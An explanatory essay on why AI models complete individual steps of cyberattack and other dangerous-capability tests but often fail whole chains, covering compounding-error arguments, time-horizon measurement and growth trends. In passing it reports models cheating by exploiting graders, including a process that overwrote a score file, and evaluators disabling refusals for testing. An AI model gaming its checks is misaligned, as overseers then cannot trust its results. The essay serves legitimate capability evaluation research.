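# Why AI models that can do each step of a dangerous task have failed to complete the whole, and how far that gap has closed

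## Steps, chains and how completion is measured

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on how Anthropic's AI model performed in hacking exercises. The model solved expert-level, self-contained security puzzles 73% of the time. It also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

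Newer models have done much better, but in tests of dangerous abilities, models often complete most of the steps and still fail the whole task. Why this happens, and whether it will continue, matters a good deal for how much harm a capable model could help someone do. The answers depend partly on what evaluators count as a step and what they count as the whole task.

### The terms

A step is one action or sub-goal in a longer task that an evaluator can score separately. Tests define steps of very different sizes, so a count of completed steps means little unless the reader knows the definition used. In The Last Ones, a step averages a little under 40 minutes of expert time. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of harmless programming work, treats a complete engineering request as one step and allows the model two to four hours for it. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a test of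 office work, counts every call to the language model as a step.

A chain is an ordered set of steps in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In a network attack, for example, a password stolen from one machine may be the only way into the next. Zeng and colleagues enforce this dependence strictly by starting each step from the code the model left at the previous step, never from a clean reference solution, so a bad early decision stays in the code. Chains can also branch. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, lays out its scenarios as attack trees, which are diagrams of the alternative routes to a goal and what each route requires.

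End-to-end completion means finishing the whole chain in one attempt without human help. The evaluator chooses where the chain starts and ends. AISI's simulated networks start with the attacker already inside the network, while *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers both breaking in through a web application and the attack inside afterwards. Completing the shorter chain does not show that a model could complete the longer one.

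The puzzles in the opening example are capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. Each is a self-contained problem that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the "flag". A CTF usually tests one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack needs many dependent steps across several machines. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), which describes AISI's move from CTFs to ranges, Mahmoud Ghanem said the puzzles lacked realism, complexity and any good imitation of defensive monitoring. Ranges have only partly fixed this. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The American research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests should now include defenders who respond.

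Outside computer security, the corresponding term is "acquisition pathway", the sequence of stages by which someone would obtain a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Some stages are planning and paperwork, which a model can attempt directly, and others are laboratory work, where it can only advise. The term also applies to tests of self-replication, such as the RepliBench benchmark that AISI published in April 2025, in which the things to acquire are money, computing power and working copies of the model.

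A language model by itself only generates text. To attack a network, it needs an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, keeps notes and starts the next round. A poor scaffold can make a good model fail. A long attack produces more text than a model can process at once. For its longest puzzle runs, AISI therefore added a compaction tool, which let the models keep track of more of their own history (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*).

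The scaffold also enforces a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The budget is a rough measure of the computation the model may use. When it runs out, the attempt ends, and the evaluator records the same failure whether the model was making no progress or was two steps from the goal. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges but only 2.5 million when it measures time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The low cap keeps models from different years comparable, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that it makes the measurements understate what the models can do.

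### Three scores

Evaluators report three different numbers that are easy to confuse. They can test steps in isolation and report the share the model passes, or run the whole chain and report either the average number of steps completed or the share of attempts that finish.

An invented example with two models and a ten-step chain shows how much these measures can differ. The evaluator first tests each step separately, giving the model the correct results of the earlier steps. Model A always passes nine of the steps but never passes step 8. Model B passes every step nine times in ten, so both models score 90%.

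Then both models try the whole ten-step chain, and an attempt ends at the first failure. Model A always completes seven steps and fails the eighth. Model B has a 90% chance of completing each step it reaches, so it completes 5.9 steps on average and finishes about 35% of its attempts (0.9^10).

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on isolated steps | 90% | 90% |
| Average steps completed, out of 10 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
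| Attempts that finish | 0% | 35% |
| Chance of at least one finish in ten attempts | 0% | 99% |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would call model A the stronger. It has never finished.

Partial credit of this kind has been common since *AgentBoard* (2024) reported a "progress rate" alongside the usual success rate, and benchmark designers have found different ways to keep it from overstating a model's ability. *TheAgentCompany* bases half its score on the fraction of points earned and awards the other half only if the whole task is complete. Under that rule model A gets 0.35 and model B averages 0.47, which reverses their order. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of web browsing, marks a requirement as failed if anything it depends on has failed, and counts a task as a success only when every requirement passes. For questions about serious harm, the share of finished attempts is usually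 the more relevant number. Average progress is still useful because an intruder who gets through seven steps may already have stolen something, and a skilled person could take over at step 8.

Between the isolated test and the full run, evaluators can also measure the step success rate, which is the probability that a model completes a step given that it has reached it. *HospitalBench* (2026), which tests models on chains of simulated hospital chores, reports its results this way, as the pass rate of each sub-task given a pass on the one before. The rate can differ from the isolated score for the same step because, in a real run, the model arrives with its own earlier mistakes, a long history and less budget. If a model passes a step 90% of the time in isolation but 60% of the time inside the chain, something about the chain is lowering its performance. The comparison is less reliable for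 late steps because only the attempts that went well reach them, so those rates are based on few runs, and on the luckier ones.

CTF scores are an even looser guide. The puzzles in AISI's suite are separate problems that draw on skills similar to those needed for The Last Ones, not steps taken from it. A high CTF score therefore makes it likely that a model can do the steps of a range, but doesn't show that it can do any particular one.

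Evaluators also have to check that a model completed the task legitimately. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It warns that the measured result can depend heavily on how evaluators treat such runs. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders before release. In one early version, a background process could pass the step by overwriting the file that held the score.

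### What repeated attempts change

Running a model ten times instead of once makes all three averages more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower them. The best result tends to improve with more attempts, and many evaluators report it too. Zeng and colleagues give both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of tasks that a model solves within four attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* likewise reports average success and the number of scenarios solved at least once. For partial credit, *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) takes the best progress over several attempts at each task.

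With ten attempts instead of one, model B's chance of finishing at least once rises from 35% to 99%. It will almost certainly pass every isolated step at least once, and its best run will nearly always cover all ten steps. Model A's results do not change, and its best run is still seven steps. Repetition therefore helps to separate bad luck from inability, but ten attempts, a usual number on AISI's ranges, do this only roughly. A model that finishes a quarter of the time on average will still fail ten times in a row in about one series out of eighteen, so ten failures do not prove that a model cannot finish.

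Whether the average or the best result matters more depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. An attacker who can restart from scratch, unnoticed, cares about the best attempt and the total cost of getting it. AISI and Irregular measure this as cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A full 100-million-token attempt on a range cost roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, model B would need about $244 per finished attack, too little to deter most attackers. But if the target company watches its network, the first failure may alert the defenders, and model B's 35% completion rate is then the more relevant measure.

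Within a single attempt, a model that notices a command has failed and tries another way uses some extra tokens but may lose nothing else. Such recoveries raise the step success rate, which is one reason larger token budgets can turn failed attempts into completed ones.

### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block misuse. These safeguards can hide a model's ability in a test, because a refusal at step 4 gets the same score as a real inability at step 4, and a chain gives the model many chances to refuse. The most informative tests therefore run with safeguards off, meaning that the evaluators have disabled the refusals and filters or that nothing in the test triggers them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models with safeguards off, and AISI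 cautions that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and what METR calls a "railfree" version.

Testing with safeguards off reflects how some people will use open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public. Anyone can download these models, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. For closed models, the same testing shows what the model could do if someone found a way round its protections.

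The gap between completing steps and completing the whole task also matters because, while it lasts, it protects people even when safeguards fail. If a model no longer refuses but still cannot finish the chain, the user has to supply the missing steps, and most people who might want to attack a hospital's network do not know how. A specialist does, and can use the model to work faster. Irregular makes the same distinction in *CyScenarioBench*, between models that speed up capable operators and models that make attackers out of people who were not capable before. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is for the company to find that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

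### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

AISI points out that the record of where a model stalls does not by itself show why, because the model may lack the skill for that step or be unable to sustain a long plan. There are three possible explanations. The first is that length itself defeats models, because small chances of error add up. Failures should then be scattered along the chain, and adding more steps of the same difficulty should make completion rarer. The second is that models lack only reliability and budget, and that progress supplies both. Newer models and larger token budgets should then make it possible to complete the same chains. Failures should be scattered under both explanations, but only the second implies that they are temporary. The third is that a few bottleneck steps determine whether a model finishes. Attempts should then keep ending at the same place,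 as model A's do, extra tokens should help little, and a model that gets help at that place should go on to finish.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built a security task in which a model sees a piece of information and must use it after 2, 8 or 20 compulsory actions. The versions are meant to differ only in length, so lower success on the longer ones suggests that length is the cause. The researchers also record whether the model ever saw the information, because a model that never found it cannot have forgotten it. To test a suspected bottleneck, they interrupt some runs with a hint that removes the obstacle and others with an equally long message that gives no help. If only the hint gets the model past the obstacle, the hint's content made the difference, rather than the interruption.

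## The view that length itself defeats models

In the ten-step example, Model B passed each step with the same probability p, whatever had happened before, and a single failure ended its attempt. Such a model completes two steps with probability p × p and n steps with probability p^n, which shrinks with every added step because p is less than 1. A model can therefore be good at every step of an attack and still hardly ever complete the attack.

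Average progress follows from the same assumptions. The chance of completing at least k steps is p^k, so the average number completed is p + p² + … + p^n, which equals p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p). The Last Ones has 32 steps. For a chain of that length, and for one twice as long, the formulas give:

| Step success rate | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Chance of finishing 64 steps |
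|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 | 53% |

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about nine of the 32 steps on average and finishes roughly one attempt in 29. To finish half its attempts, it would need a step success rate of 97.9%. To finish nine in ten, it could fail only about one step in 300. Claude Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts, which corresponds to a step success rate of about 96.3%. That rate predicts an average of 18 steps, and the model averaged 22, but ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the difference.

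The argument for a lasting barrier rests on the longest chain that a model can finish at least half the time. That chain has ln 0.5 / ln p steps, or roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step, which is about 7 steps at p = 0.90 and 69 at p = 0.99. Cutting the failure rate tenfold makes the chain about ten times as long. On this view, however much models improve, there will always be a length beyond which they fail more often than not.

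### LeCun's compounding errors

The best-known version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. Language models are autoregressive: they produce one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a bad token remains in the input for everything that follows. In a thread on X, LeCun let e be the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^n with each token counted as a step. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. On this argument, the remedy would be a model that does not generate text autoregressively.

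LeCun repeated the argument in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether the truth might exert a "gravitational pull", since most training text is roughly right. LeCun said no. Developers can train a model on the questions people usually ask, but these are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and the model may produce nonsense in response to the rest. LeCun therefore thinks e will stay above zero. This reasoning doesn't support the separate claim that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in the same interview.

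LeCun has not softened his view since. In slides from a September 2025 seminar, described in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he gave the same formula, mentioned independence in brackets, and added "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still considered language models essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

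Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, asks whether real systems make errors that are independent and that they cannot undo. Taken literally, the formula is hard to reconcile with what agents now do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for an attempt on The Last Ones. Even if the model wrote only a million of them, finishing three attempts in ten would require an e of about one in 800,000. Agents run commands that fail and make wrong guesses far more often than that, so most of their mistakes cannot be fatal.

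A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* made much the same reply: a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong estimate and then correct it, so its chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text grows. LeCun could answer that a mistake the model later corrects never left the tree of correct answers. That preserves the formula, but e is then no longer the rate of visible mistakes, and there is no particular reason for it to be the same at the tenth token and the millionth.

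### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied reasoning similar to LeCun's to agents carrying out tasks instead of models answering questions, and measured length in human working time instead of tokens. He used data from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) had assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, estimated how long each would take a person, and plotted the models' success rate against that time. The success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

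Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. This is called a constant hazard rate, and it also describes radioactive decay. Under this model, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

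The result of p^n depends on what the evaluator counts as a step. Measuring task length in human minutes avoids this problem, because under Ord's model six ten-minute tasks in a row are exactly as hard as one hour-long task. The model also implies that an agent's 99% time horizon is about a seventieth of its half-life, so an agent that completes hour-long tasks with 50% reliability would reach 99% only on tasks of under a minute.

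Ord tested the proposal in two ways. A constant hazard rate implies that the 80% time horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, these fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two.

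That comparison was made by eye, and Ord said that a formal statistical test was still to be done. He claimed that a roughly constant failure rate seemed to fit METR's tasks, but not that the pattern would hold on other sets of tasks. If so, it was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Some results already fit a constant rate less well. Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts about three times. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and should have been down to 6% at twelve hours, but were still above 20%.

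In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He did so because of a new fit to METR's data using the Weibull curve, which adds a parameter, k, for how the hazard changes over time. A k of 1 means a constant rate, a lower k means that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on, and a higher k means that it becomes more likely to fail. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant rate. On a task a quarter as long as that horizon, it succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 84% under a constant rate. Success would still fall with length, but more gradually than p^n implies.

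But the Weibull fit doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours for an agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent would complete 45% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, it would complete 20% of two-hour tasks, but it would actually complete 36%, because nearly all its successes at either length are on easy tasks. The overall curve would suggest a declining hazard even though the hazard is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that no curve of this type, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during each task.

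Zhao learned more from repeated runs. If an agent's hazard is constant, it should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In METR's older data release, doubling the length lowered the success rate more than repeating the task did for all five of the strongest models, which points to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the same was true of three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way, but of none when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. No version of the analysis that Zhao counts as evidence pointed clearly to a falling hazard.

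A rising hazard would support the length view, since it would make long chains even harder than p^n implies. But the same pattern could appear because tasks that take people longer are also harder per minute from the start. Records of whether an agent finished generally aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They show what happens during a task only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps set as a short task, and that assumption failed in Zhao's own controlled experiments.

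### What the early agents did

These arguments seemed plausible partly because early agents behaved much as the arguments predict. In a METR study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built three agents on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent had one run at each of twelve tasks related to gaining resources and making copies of itself. When a model refused, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the model continue, so the results give some indication of ability.

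Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on the four simplest tasks, such as finding a password on a computer or making a phone call through an online service. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The researchers observed that agents often made plausible plans and "executed many individual steps", but failed to overcome difficulties on the complex tasks.

One of those tasks was to obtain a consenting student's university password with a fraudulent email. One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, wrote an email tailored to that person, built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and then repeatedly clicked the wrong element of a web-hosting site. The first mistake spoiled work that came much later, as expected if errors compound. But length was not the only problem. All four agents also failed to set up a Bitcoin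 wallet, which is not a long task. For one agent, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop. These agents could rarely get past any obstacle, and longer tasks contain more obstacles.

Models began to handle their own mistakes better fairly soon. Kwa and colleagues reviewed roughly 30 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and a similar number by a later model. They found that the older model tended to repeat its mistakes and that the later one was markedly better at adapting to them.

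The other influential early result came from hacking puzzles. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, took 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions and tried them on eight models. For difficulty they used the time the fastest human team had needed, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They ran every puzzle in two ways. In the unguided version the model had up to 15 rounds of action to find the flag. In the guided version it answered a series of questions about the intermediate steps, such as which file contains the leaked password, with up to five rounds for each. The last question asked for the flag. Refusals were rare. With one attempt per puzzle, the four models that did best unguided scored as follows:

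| Model | Whole puzzles solved, unguided | Flag found, guided | Subtasks passed, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

OpenAI's o1-preview passed almost half of the subtasks but solved only a tenth of the puzzles. Without guidance, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. These results could be read as strong support for the view that length itself defeats models.

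The guided runs give less support to the view that length is the obstacle. Guidance splits a puzzle into short questions and gives the model more rounds in total, so it should help a great deal if that view is right. It helped four of the eight models and hurt three, and it never changed a model's total by more than three puzzles out of 40. It did more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the researchers allowed three attempts and a more flexible terminal, raising the model's score from 20% to 27.5% and letting it solve a puzzle that had taken people two hours. On the hardest puzzle, however, no model could carry out the attack even after the questions had pointed to the right technique. Zhang and colleagues thought the models lacked the "insights" that take experts time to find. Puzzles that take people longer need more of these insights, so the 11-minute ceiling probably reflected difficulty at least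 as much as length.

Cybench can no longer serve as evidence that length defeats models. Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles it attempted, succeeding on all ten tries at each. The company no longer considers the benchmark informative about its strongest models.

### What the argument has to assume

Getting from step success rates to p^n requires assuming that errors are independent, that the model cannot recover from them, and that the steps are equally hard. Proponents of the argument defend some of these assumptions more than others.

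The assumption of independence has the weakest defence. LeCun states it openly but doesn't argue for it, and the evidence is against it. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a separate 43.9% chance at each of five subtasks, the number in Cybench's example puzzle, it would complete them all less than 2% of the time, yet it solved 17.5% of the puzzles. Its successes were bunched on the puzzles it found easy. METR's data show the same bunching. According to figures that Zhao quotes from Nguyen and Fithian, a model's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, when about 60% would be expected under independence. This bunching means that models finish more often than their average step success rate suggests, and that a second attempt at a failed task helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

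LeCun and Ord both defend something close to the assumption that a model does not recover from a failed step, LeCun on principle and Ord as an inference about the agents of early 2025. If a model instead repairs a share r of its failed steps, its effective step success rate rises from p to p + (1 − p)r, and its chance of finishing n steps is that effective rate raised to the power n. A model that starts at 90% and repairs half of its failures has an effective rate of 95%, and its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 3% to 19%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 72%.

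The assumption is most convincing where mistakes are permanent. An intruder can crash the only vulnerable server, lock the one account it has a password for, or alert someone who then disconnects the machine, and careful rethinking can't undo any of these. AISI's ranges, which nobody defends, leave out much of this kind of failure.

Ord's model assumes only that difficulty is even per minute of human work, so some steps can be harder than others, and he accepted that some tasks might be harder per minute too. When steps differ, success still falls with length, because the chance of finishing is the product of the separate success rates, but a single hard step can matter more than length. Suppose a model passes each of 31 steps 99% of the time and one other step 10% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 96%, which would give it a 29% chance of finishing if all 32 steps were equally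 hard, but its actual chance is 7%. Adding ten more easy steps would lower that chance by less than one percentage point, while bringing the hard step up to 99% would raise it to 72%.

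## The view that the gap is temporary

The math of long chains is also the strongest reason to expect models to finish them. Cutting the failure rate per step tenfold makes the chain that a model finishes half the time about ten times as long. For example, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% extends that chain from 69 steps to 693. An evaluator who tested only isolated steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point and might conclude that progress had nearly stopped, even though the model could now carry out attacks ten times as long.

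For any particular chain, the change comes fairly suddenly. If models finish a chain 3% of the time, they will finish it 90% of the time once the length they can manage has doubled five times. That takes about two years if each doubling takes five months. On this view, every chain goes through a period in which models can do the steps but rarely complete the whole, and results from that period are a poor guide to the next few years.

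Better recovery from mistakes multiplies the effect of making fewer of them. A model that gets 90% of steps right on the first try and repairs nine in ten of its failures performs like one with a step success rate of 99%. If developers then made first-try failures ten times rarer, the length of chain the model could finish half the time would grow from 69 steps to 693.

A larger token budget can also close some of the gap without any change to the model. Suppose a model gets each step right only half the time, but detects its failures and may try each step up to seven times. It would get past 99.2% of steps and finish a 32-step chain 78% of the time. With one try per step, it would finish about once in four billion attempts. Most steps would succeed on the first or second try, so the model would average only about two tries per step. The calculation assumes that a failed try does no damage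 and that each new try has the same chance of success as the last.

### How evaluators measure a time horizon

Evaluators mostly measure progress with time horizons instead of step success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the standard method. METR pays software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to a few very slow people than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

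METR then connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and gives the model six independent runs on each task in the main set. Every run has a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers examine suspicious runs for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

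1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 33% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. The curve only summarises how success varies with task length and, unlike Ord's half-life, assumes nothing about what happens during a task.

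A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon can therefore grow because a model becomes more consistent, as the algebra above supposes, or because it learns to do tasks that it previously could not do at all, and the horizon alone does not show which has happened.

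AISI applies the same general method to hacking, using self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its headline figures use an 80% threshold and the cap of 2.5 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

### How fast horizons have grown

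In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At the newer rate, horizons grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. Leaving out any one model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

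Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, ran a separate study of hacking with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time at tasks that take experts about three hours. In earlier work, *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) reported a doubling time of roughly five months, when the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters used other benchmarks and gave each model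 a single attempt, so the thirtyfold difference between six minutes and three hours does not measure growth.

The Lyptus study also shows that a model's horizon depends heavily on its token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's own doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress, and it came from letting the same model work for longer. AISI found something similar on one of its longest tasks. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed the task under the budget cap but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The budget caused those failures, but a reader who saw only the capped score could easily have mistaken them for a lack of skill.

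Horizons for ordinary software work have grown at least as fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The long-run figure, going back to 2019, is about seven months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a benchmark of machine-learning problems and arrives at 4.8 months. Because all three projects tested Claude Opus 4.6, their results can be set side by side:

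| Tests | Doubling time | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking | 5.7 months since 2024 | about 3 hours |
| METR, mainly software | 4.3 months since 2023 | about 12 hours |
| WeirdML, machine learning | 4.8 months since mid-2023 | about 38 hours |

The same model's horizon differs about twelvefold from one test to another, but the doubling times are similar. The evidence is therefore stronger for the pace of improvement than for how long a task any given model can do.

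Forecasters who knew these trends well still guessed too low. In January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

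METR published its latest estimate on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so models reached the upper end of Cotra's range with more than a month of the year left.

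### How far to trust the trend

The most serious weakness is in the data on long tasks, which matter most for an attack on a whole network. AISI's suite contains only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token cap, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to find the task length at which success drops to 80%, but this requires some failures, and these models hardly failed. The upper error margins on their horizons are therefore very wide, and AISI cannot say how quickly their reliability would decline on longer tasks. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

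METR ran into the same limit. Its new suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. METR (2026) later tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's ability, but did not find one. The model still occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

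Even the tasks with human timings leave room for error, because METR averages only successful human attempts and some tasks had very few. When ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failed attempts too, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

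If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would also be doubled, and the ratio between an old model and a new one would stay the same. The measured pace of growth is wrong only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though the public data don't show whether it did. Those people's times would be too short for a typical expert, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. If the times for the longest tasks are overestimated, horizons would be growing more slowly than measured, and most of the human times in METR's November suite are estimates.

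The choice of tasks has affected the estimates more than the way people were timed on them. When METR replaced its old suite with the larger one, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

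Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more basic problem with METR's curve, which treats each doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty for a model. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between about two minutes and 30 minutes of human time. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models were crossing that flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in time horizons in those years was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, where all the growth since early 2025 has taken place, Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption, so the problem affects the recent trend less than the older one.

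Cheating also inflates scores on long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed runs that its graders had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. The token cap, by contrast, lowers scores. AISI found that the newest models gain the most from larger token budgets, so a fixed low cap probably hides some of their improvement over older models.

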